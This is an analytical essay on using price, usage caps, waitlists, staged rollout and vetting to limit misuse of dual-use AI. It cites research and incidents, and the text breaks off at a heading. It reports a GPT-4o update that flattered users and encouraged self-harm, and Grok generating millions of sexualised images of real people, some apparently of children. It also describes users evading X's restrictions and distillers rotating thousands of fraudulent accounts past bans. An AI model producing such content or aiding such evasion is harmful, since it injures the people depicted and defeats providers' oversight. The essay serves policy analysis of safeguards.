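# Price, waitlists and tiered access as ways of controlling risky AI deployment

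## What access limits are and the argument for them

An access limit is a rule about who may use an AI capability, how much they may use it, or when they may start. A company that runs a powerful AI system can charge for a feature, cap each account's use, keep applicants in a queue, release the system in stages, or restrict it to people the company has checked. Companies do these things partly to make money and partly because computing power is scarce. The same rules also affect safety when a capability is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. Their requests would often be much the same, so the provider has to decide on other grounds who gets an answer, or who gets one first.

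### Why a provider can limit access at all

Many commercial AI models run only on their provider's computers. Customers use them through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. The provider measures and bills usage in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The provider's control comes entirely from the fact that every request passes through its machines. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a provider that hosts its model can still monitor usage, slow down or revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or withdraw the model after release.

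An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

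A company can also restore hosted access after withdrawing it. In mid-June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, after the government had relaxed the controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can withdraw a model file that is already on thousands of private hard drives. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a company can openly release a closed model at any time but can never reverse that release.

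Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model's weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, though a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The largest models also require expensive hardware and real expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements limit access somewhat as a price would, but the developer does not set them and cannot raise them. Built-in protections can be cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

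### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the standard account of controlled hosting. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information (a file that people can copy and inspect) and a tool that people can use. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to publish. Shevlane thinks this cannot work well for dual-use technology, because anyone who knows enough to use the system for good can also use it for harm.

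He gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft feared that its replies would be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This kept out users who gave up but placed no limits on those who found substitute code online. Hosting avoids this all-or-nothing choice because the developer keeps the model file and lets people use the model only in certain ways.

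Structured access then needs two sets of controls:

- **Use controls** govern who uses the system, for what, when and how. A developer can build them into the software, or into the procedure by which users reach it. If it does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses, it can strip medical text from the training data, or it can leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.
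- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from altering or copying the system in order to escape the use controls. They include keeping the weights private, defending them against theft, and restricting how many answers one customer can collect. The last of these guards against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

Without controls on copying, someone can copy the model and remove the controls on its use. This is one reason Shevlane does not count OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which smaller versions came out first, as structured access.

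### Access limits and safeguards

Use controls in Shevlane's sense cover both safeguards and access limits. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Many providers add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks the risky ones. Access limits restrict who can use a model, how much they can use it, or from what date. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, draw nearly the same distinction between "usage restrictions" and "user restrictions". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, also lists access restrictions separately from safety training and monitoring.

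*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system might need it too. A filter based only on the conversation must refuse both or answer both. It can look for clues about the user's purpose, but the user supplies those clues. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into a series of unremarkable technical ones, each of which the filter lets through. The paper proposes also using facts that are hard to fake from inside a chat, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate.

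In practice, access limits and classifiers affect each other. A provider may loosen its classifiers for a customer it has checked, and it may close an account whose requests repeatedly trigger them.

### Five limits

Access limits come in five common forms. A price restricts access to users who can and will pay. A usage cap limits how much one account may use in a given time. A waitlist is a queue of applicants whom the provider admits in batches. In a staged rollout, the provider widens access in steps, as Tesla did with its driver-assistance software. Each step should depend on what the last one showed. Vetting selects users by who they are and what they want the system for. The provider may verify identity by checking a customer's official documents or business records, which banks call "know your customer". It may make a one-off choice of trusted testers, who are people or organisations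 that use the system before general release. It may also run a standing vetted access programme, which gives approved users capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not get.

| Limit | Question | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Can you pay? | Casual misuse, and bulk misuse that earns little per request | A misuser with money or a stolen card |
| Usage cap | How much do you use? | Mass production or bulk copying from one account | Harm that takes only a few requests; one person with many accounts |
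| Waitlist | When is your turn? | A rush of users larger than the provider can watch | A misuser who is willing to wait |
| Staged rollout | When does your group start? | Full-scale harm from a flaw that early users reveal | Harm that shows only at full scale; a serious misuser in an early group |
| Vetting | Who are you, and what is it for? | Anonymous users, known offenders, people with no plausible need | A convincing false identity; an approved user who turns |

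Vetting is the only one of the five limits that screens for intent, and it does so indirectly. The other four filter users by traits that may or may not be related to intent, such as budget or willingness to wait. Providers often combine the limits. For example, they can use vetting to decide who gets access first in a rollout, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations.

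### The two errors

Any access limit can fail by admitting a misuser or by excluding a legitimate user. The trade-off between these errors depends heavily on how rare misusers are. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use a capability and 100 of them mean harm. The provider could refuse a tenth of applicants at random. It could run an ordinary check that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. Or it could run a strict check that catches 98% and wrongly refuses 20%.

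| Policy | Misusers admitted | Legitimate users excluded | Legitimate users excluded per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 90 | 990 | 99 |
| Ordinary check | 10 | 495 | 5.5 |
| Strict check | 2 | 1,980 | 20.2 |

The ordinary check cuts the share of misusers among those admitted from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. Although it sounds accurate, 85% of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong, because innocent applicants far outnumber misusers.

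Anderljung and Hazell judge whether this trade is worthwhile by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the ratio of misuses to legitimate uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the ratio of the share of misuses the limit catches to the share of legitimate uses it catches, multiplied by the ratio of its average effect on those misuses to its average effect on those legitimate uses. A product above 1 means the limit averts more harm than the lost use was worth.

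This example counts each applicant as one use and assumes that refusal stops a misuser completely and denies a legitimate user the whole benefit. The ordinary check then has a targetedness ratio of 90/5, or 18, and there is 1 misuser for every 99 legitimate users. The product passes 1 when the average misuser would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the average legitimate user gets benefit. For the strict check, the threshold is 20.2. But if a provider already runs the ordinary check, switching to the strict one stops only eight more misusers and shuts out 1,485 more legitimate users, so the switch is worthwhile only if the harm is at least about 186 times the benefit. That seems unlikely for a spam campaign, but a weapon that could kill thousands would easily reach that threshold.

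Real counts of either error are hard to find. Anthropic reports that between July and December 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals and the company overturned about 1,700 bans. This is only a partial count of people wrongly excluded, because it leaves out anyone who was wrongly banned and never appealed. It also measures enforcement rather than admission, since these people lost accounts they already had. Misusers who get access are even harder to count, because those the provider has not noticed look like any other customers.

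### The argument in five premises

The case for limiting access to a particular capability comes down to five premises:

1. The capability can do serious harm in few hands.
2. The limit keeps out or slows misusers more than legitimate users.
3. The limit holds long enough against evasion and substitutes.
4. Someone uses the time gained, or the smaller scale, to reduce harm.
5. The cost to those excluded is smaller than the harm avoided.

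The argument needs Premise 1 because societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by punishing it afterwards or limiting the damage. Anderljung and Hazell consider capability restrictions a blunt tool because they apply so long before anyone has done anything wrong. They think such restrictions are warranted mainly where later remedies fall short, the harm is large and a targeted restriction exists. Their examples include a 2021 experiment in which two researchers took a drug-discovery program, reversed its penalty for toxicity and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a predicted lethality above that of known nerve agents. This took only two people and a laptop, although making and spreading such a substance would take a good deal more.

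The targetedness ratio measures the comparison in premise 2. A limit that is equally likely to refuse everyone works as a lottery. Delaying access counts as well as refusing it, and some proposals aim to give defenders a lead. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, calls this "differential access" and suggests promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few chosen defenders.

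Evasion and substitutes, the subject of premise 3, are separate problems. An evader gets into the limited system with a false name or a borrowed account, while someone with a substitute doesn't need to get in. Open-weight models are one possible substitute, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advanced ones only several months behind the best closed models. In the invented population, if half of the 90 misusers refused by the ordinary check find something equally good elsewhere, the check stops only 45, and the harm needed to justify it doubles to 11 times the benefit. The researchers with the laptop had built their program from public data and software, so no provider could have refused them.

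This is why policy writers speak of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds only a little.

If a limit only gives people more time, its value depends on how they use it, which is premise 4. Shah and colleagues point out that defensive institutions adapt slowly to new kinds of misuse, and they want AI to help harden society's defences, for instance by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure. A three-month head start can help a software maker a great deal, but only if it hears about the flaw and spends the time fixing it. Similarly, a provider with only a thousand users can study what they do and fix what goes wrong, but the smaller scale helps only if the provider does this.

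Premise 5 weighs all this against the losses. Some people cannot do their work, or have to do it with a worse tool. Other losses can increase risk. Anderljung and Hazell observe that academics who lose access to frontier models can no longer scrutinise them, and *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get similar capabilities anyway while the defenders whom a provider turned away go without. Shevlane discusses a problem that counting refused applicants would not reveal, which is that companies that profit from selling the technology also gain the power to decide who may use it. He replies that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead.

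## Price as a filter on users

A provider that charges for a capability limits access to it, whether or not it means to. The effect on misuse depends on a comparison that every would-be user makes. Call the value of a use to the user *V*, the price of one unit (a token, an image, an email) *p*, and the number of units the use takes *q*. The user buys when

*V* > *p* × *q*

or, per unit, when *V*/*q* is greater than *p*. As a provider raises its price, it first loses the uses that are worth least per unit. Harm to other people appears nowhere in the formula. A higher price therefore removes misuse faster than legitimate use only where misusers value each unit less than legitimate users do. Where misusers value it more, the legitimate users leave first. Tesla's charge for its driver-assistance software has the same weakness, since it selects drivers by budget and not by how carefully they drive.

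*V* is the gain over the user's next best option, so someone who can get the same thing free elsewhere will pay nothing. For a crime, *V* is also an expected value, which is the payoff times the chance of success, minus the expected punishment.

Spam, prank images and ransomware differ widely in how much they are worth to the people who make them. A spammer earns a tiny fraction of a cent per message, so even a very low price per message makes spam unprofitable. Someone who wants to embarrass a classmate with a fake picture might pay a dollar for it. An $8 fee would stop most such people, but it would also stop most people who only want a harmless picture, such as one of their cat in a hat. A ransomware gang, which locks a company's computers and demands money to unlock them, may hope for millions from one attack, and no price that ordinary customers would accept comes near that.

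How the provider charges also matters. With a per-unit fee, the total cost rises with use, while a monthly subscription costs the same regardless of use. At $8 a month, a subscriber who makes one image pays $8 for it, while one who makes 800 pays a cent per image. A subscription therefore mostly turns away occasional users and keeps prolific ones, but stopping bulk misuse requires the opposite.

### Charging for email

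Spam suits this kind of filter better than almost any other misuse, and researchers argued for years about whether a charge could stop it. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time for each email instead of money. The sender's computer would solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. In hashcash, the best-known later version, the sender's computer runs the recipient's address, the time and a number through a scrambling function, changing the number each time until the result begins with enough zeros. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but someone who sends millions would not have enough computers to solve all the puzzles.

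In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They put a spammer's running costs at about a dollar per machine per day and allowed another dollar for the spammer's pay. Spammers at the time charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and some of the advertised goods had profit margins of $50 or more, so Laurie and Clayton thought the old price could return. At that price, a machine earns two dollars a day by sending 2,000 messages. Each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to limit a machine to 2,000 messages a day.

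The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, and the limit was 33 times that. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzle designs ran about four times faster on some computers than on others, which cut the margin for legitimate senders to 8 times.

Many spammers paid nothing for their machines because they sent their mail through other people's computers, some of which they had taken over with viruses. If they controlled a million of these, holding spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that took nearly six minutes for each. That limit is only about four times what the average legitimate machine sent, and many legitimate senders were well above average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and concluded that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers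 would also stop a significant share of honest senders. Charging real money instead would have been expensive, at $91 billion a year for a charge of one cent per email, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu reports that giving every sender the same puzzle would have blocked the 13% of users who sent the most. Liu accepted the earlier figures but proposed a hard puzzle for unknown senders and known spammers, and an easy one for senders with a clean record. This looked promising because more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. Using two puzzles could well have worked better, but it would have sorted senders mostly by their record and used the hard puzzle only to enforce the result.

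Both problems that Laurie and Clayton identified also apply to AI. When someone misuses a model through a stolen account, the account's owner pays. And some of the heaviest users of a dual-use model, who would pay the most, are the people a provider would most like to help.

### What an attack costs in tokens

Providers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview, the model released under that project, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants pay these prices after an initial period in which Anthropic provides up to $100 million in usage credits. A security job in which the model reads 5 million tokens of code and writes 1 million would then cost $250 (5 × $25 plus 1 × $125).

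Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for that newer model. The same job would cost $80 if it took the same number of tokens, though the newer model may need more or fewer. The price per token of Anthropic's leading cybersecurity model therefore fell by 68% between April and November 2026, while the model's abilities grew with the new version. A company that relied on price for safety would have had to raise it. Anthropic relies on vetting instead, and sells both models only to organisations it has approved.

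Prices at this level could still deter a spammer. At $40 per million output tokens, a 250-token message costs one cent to write, 200 times what a spammer charged to send one in 2004. A spammer charging the 2004 rate couldn't afford to have Mythos 5.2 write a separate message to every recipient. But the spammer could have it write one message and send a million copies, or could use a much cheaper model, since spam doesn't need the best one.

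The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hacking test on a simulated company network, the hardest that this UK government body had built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 in model usage and took 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of $429.

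The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The $168 also covers only the model, while a real gang has to choose a victim, negotiate and launder the money.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack would bring in $2 million and that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each attempt is then worth $20,000 before other costs, about 119 times the median cost of the model. Even if other costs came to half of that, the provider would have to multiply its price by about 60 to make the attack unprofitable, and few honest customers would stay at that price.

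Defenders may also need more tokens than attackers, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to look for all of them. If a company's software has a hundred components and each takes a $250 job to check, the defender pays $25,000, while an attacker who finds a flaw in the first one pays $250. A large bank can afford $25,000, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library probably can't without something like the free credits that Anthropic gives open-source defenders. For the most valuable attacks, then, price fails premise 2 and may even hinder defenders more than attackers.

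Price has some effect on smaller attacks. If breaking into a small firm is worth $300 to a criminal, the attack is unprofitable at a cost of $429 but profitable at $168. Falling prices therefore make more victims worth attacking, and a price that doesn't prevent the worst attack may still reduce the number of attacks.

### The Grok paywall

The clearest test of using price to control a misused AI feature came in January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could reply to anyone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The feature was free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

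During December 2025, more and more users asked Grok to undress women in photos. The requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. For the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. They found more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

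Two groups estimated how many of these were sexualised:

- The New York Times ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models. One picked out images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41% of all posts, or 1.8 million images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of adults or children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate of about three million, out of 4.6 million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in all.

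The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Both methods classify what an image shows, not whether the person in it consented, so neither is an exact count of abuse. But *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people's posts, so most users were not altering photos they had just posted themselves.

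On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* gives the price as $8 a month and quotes the message inviting non-subscribers to subscribe to "unlock these features". But Grok's separate app and website stayed free. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), reports that the website required no login, bank card or proof of age. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves and got back a version in a bikini.

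On 14 January X announced a second restriction, under which Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

### How much of the fall came from the price?

Conger and colleagues describe the drop in images after the paywall only as significant. AI Forensics found that verified users, who on X are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, the total would have fallen by roughly 78%.

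The other figure comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one 24-hour period before the paywall. A later count credited to her, which has circulated second-hand, put the rate after the paywall at about 1,500 an hour, also a fall of 78%. The match is probably partly luck, because one figure covers all images and the other only sexualised ones, and because some users must have subscribed.

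Other things were changing too. Several governments had opened investigations, Musk had warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences, and some users may have lost interest. Even a 78% cut from the average during the surge would have left about 108,000 images a day on X, three times the number before the surge.

The content block seems to have reduced the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing. In AI Forensics' samples, this share fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13–14 January. A price changes who can ask but not what Grok will draw, so it could have caused this fall only if subscribers had wanted very different pictures from everyone else, which is hard to believe. AI Forensics also attributes the change to new safeguards, which X had apparently begun to apply by the time it announced them.

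| Period | Rule on X | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Free, with daily limits | 311,762 images (Conger and colleagues) |
| 31 December–8 January | Free, with daily limits, until the last day | More than 4.4 million images (Conger and colleagues) |
| From 8–9 January | Subscribers only | Verified users' share of images rises from 22% to nearly all (AI Forensics) |
| 13–14 January | Subscribers only; content block announced on the 14th | Share in minimal clothing below 10%, down from about half (AI Forensics) |

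Most likely, the paywall cut the number of images on X by about three quarters, and the content block then removed most of the remaining sexualised ones. Neither figure covers what people made on the app and website.

AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, after both changes. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some of it depicted politicians or people who might have been minors. Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* reports that users could get round X's restrictions through the website or through Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image and video tool. The sample shows that these routes still worked, but not how many people switched to them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that, months later, the magazine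 WIRED found explicit fake images of celebrities made with Grok Imagine.

The paywall was probably not well targeted. AI Forensics' 22% covers images of every kind, so it can't be used to tell whether abusers were less likely than others to be subscribers. If they were equally likely, the paywall excluded abusers and other users at the same rate, as a lottery would, and its targetedness ratio was 1. Such a limit is a poor safeguard when only one user in a hundred means harm, but on X in early January perhaps half the uses were harmful. When misuse is that common and the lost benefit is a novelty picture, even an untargeted limit does more good than harm, and X was right to choose it over doing nothing.

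Filtering requests would have been a better option for X than charging users. CIR collected about 1,600 requests for abusive images from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone. A simple filter could have blocked many of these. The content block that X introduced a few days later was much better targeted than the price, and it also applied to subscribers.

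### Does payment make misusers easier to trace?

A paywall can also deter people because paying customers usually leave a name and a card number. CIR makes the best case for this, arguing that subscribers are easier to identify and that someone the company has banned can't open ten new accounts as easily if each needs billing details. X also accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens the link to a real person, but CIR argues that even this puts off casual abusers.

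Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, disagreed in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). He told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so paying had not deterred them.

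Refuge, a British charity that supports survivors of domestic abuse, acknowledged that a paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace. But it still called the change "the monetisation of abuse" and said that traceability offers little comfort when so few people are convicted of intimate image abuse. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service".

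Both sides have a point, because traceability is only useful if someone acts on it. CIR had no billing records, yet it found at least partial location data for 16 of the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample. X could have suspended those accounts whether or not their owners paid. A card on file would have helped X keep the owners out and helped the police find them, but a company can get that benefit by requiring a card without charging anything. If the fee adds little safety beyond the card check, the main reason left for it is revenue, and Refuge's accusation is fair.

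### The seller's conflict of interest

A provider that uses price as a safeguard earns money from every misuser who is willing to pay. During the Grok surge, X also benefited from the attention while it had to decide how far to restrict the feature. On 6 January its head of product announced that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, although he did not mention the images.

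There is no reason to expect the price that brings in the most revenue to be the one that prevents the most harm. Adding the expected damage to the price would make honest customers pay for other people's crimes. If one use in a hundred does $10,000 of harm, the surcharge would be $100 per use. Unless the law required otherwise, the provider would keep the money and the victims would get nothing. A competitor without the surcharge would also take much of the business. Commercial incentives often favour giving heavy spenders more access instead, and some providers raise a customer's usage limits as its spending grows.

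One remedy is to charge for access without letting payment decide who gets it. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, which gives approved users models that refuse fewer security requests. Its help page says that a purchase or commercial agreement does not by itself guarantee access. OpenAI also considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, the risks, and whether they can help strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A ransomware gang that could easily pay for the tokens would therefore also have to pass as a legitimate security team.

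## Caps on how much each account can use

Since a flat subscription does little to restrain heavy users, providers often add usage caps.

Rate limits, the caps that cover the shortest periods, restrict the number of requests or tokens per minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a method called a token bucket (these tokens are not units of text). Each request uses part of a customer's allowance, which refills steadily up to its maximum. A customer who uses it all has to wait for it to refill, and a limit of 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one per second.

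A quota covers a day, a week or a month, and a customer who uses it up usually has to wait for the next period. A limit on conversation length ends a chat after a set number of exchanges, although the user can start another. Many providers also sort customers into tiers, with caps that rise as an account spends more and gets older. Google's *Rate limits* gives these tiers for its Gemini models:

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending limit per 10 minutes | Monthly spending cap |
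|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Active project or free trial | None | None |
| 1 | Link a billing account | $10 | $250 |
| 2 | Pay $100 in total; 3 days since first payment | $50 | $2,000 |
| 3 | Pay $1,000 in total; 30 days since first payment | $200 | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

A new Tier 1 customer who spent at the full rate would use up the month's $250 in a little over four hours. The $1,000 for Tier 3 buys that much in Google's cloud services, so it isn't an entry fee. For a misuser who meant to spend that much anyway, the main obstacle to reaching the top tier is the 30-day wait.

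OpenAI seems to have dropped its waiting period for higher usage limits. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, an older post on its developer forum, lists a top tier that required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait, and allowed $10,000 of use a month. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $500 of credit can now use up to $200,000 a month, with no minimum account age.

All three companies apply their caps to a whole organisation or project. If they capped each API key separately, a customer could raise its limit by creating more keys. Someone willing to register under several names can still open more accounts.

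### Account-days

Suppose a task needs *Q* exchanges with a model, each consisting of a request and a reply, and the provider allows *c* exchanges per account per day. Then

accounts × days = *Q* / *c*

If each account is capped at 100 exchanges a day, a task of 16 million exchanges takes 160,000 account-days. One account would need 438 years, a thousand accounts would need 160 days, and 24,000 accounts would finish within a week. Halving the cap doubles the number of account-days, but no cap above zero makes the task impossible.

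Bans make the cap more effective. If the provider closes a misused account after *L* days on average, the task takes *Q* / (*c* × *L*) accounts. Suppose each account costs $5 to set up. If accounts last ten days, the misuser needs 16,000 of them and pays $80,000. If they last one day, the misuser pays $800,000. Cutting the cap to a tenth would raise the bill just as much, but it would also restrict every honest customer who makes more than ten requests a day. Faster detection affects honest customers only when the provider bans them by mistake, so it is usually the better way to raise a misuser's costs.

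### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation is the misuse that caps should hinder most, because copying a model from its answers takes so many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average was about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 on each.

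Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The campaigns then grew. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) covers a letter in which Anthropic described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, puts Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and gives figures for several other companies. Dividing exchanges by accounts and days gives a rough idea of how hard each campaign worked its accounts:

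| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

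The figures for longer periods are probably too low, because they were calculated as if every account stayed active throughout, when Anthropic was closing some accounts. Even so, none of the campaigns seems to have come near the ordinary rate limits. Alibaba was copying Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 1,000 requests a minute for those models. An account that sends 860 requests a day averages less than one a minute.

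The companies must have had other reasons for using so many accounts, such as replacing banned ones and avoiding notice. Free credits may also have mattered. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes proxy services that register accounts in bulk to collect sign-up credits, and that split one subscription's allowance among several customers.

A daily cap of 100 exchanges per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500, but it might not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot. Many programmers would have hit the cap, because a coding agent sends a new request at almost every step. Alibaba could also replace accounts in large numbers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A copier may not need as many exchanges as these campaigns collected, since Anthropic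 found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer.

Spreading work across many accounts leaves evidence. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and used the same payment methods, which helped Anthropic link them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. A cap that makes a copier use more accounts therefore gives investigators more links to find, if they are looking for them.

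### Harms that need only a few requests

Mass scams also depend on large numbers of messages. In April 2026, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. They exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, and Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. With a cap of 100 messages a day per account, the studio would have needed about 1,700 accounts. It was already rotating accounts through resellers, so the cap would probably have raised its costs without stopping it.

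Caps do little to prevent harms that take only a few requests. Anthropic also found a reseller's account through which one customer, a scientist, had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude wrote all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and dosing. Anthropic doesn't say that the scientist meant harm, and the proposal was about weakening a virus, but someone who did mean harm could get similar help just as quickly. A cap might have caught the reseller, whose account carried tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen customers, but an hour's work by one customer would fit within most caps.

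Hacking can also be cheap enough to fit under a usage cap. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network for a median of $168. OpenAI's lowest paid tier requires $5 in credit purchases and allows $500 of use a month, which would cover almost three such runs. A gang that expected to need a hundred attempts would spend $16,800. To make them all within a month, it would need 34 accounts at the lowest tier, or one account that had bought $500 of credit. The test lacked the safeguards that apply to ordinary accounts, and these would be a much bigger obstacle than the cap.

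Caps can hold back defenders more than attackers. Suppose a company needs to check a hundred software components at $250 each. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, which has a monthly cap of $500, it would have to stop after two until it got a higher limit. An attacker who finds a flaw in the first component never reaches the cap. Someone who steals a company's API key can also use whatever allowance the company has built up. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

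### Bing's limit on chat turns

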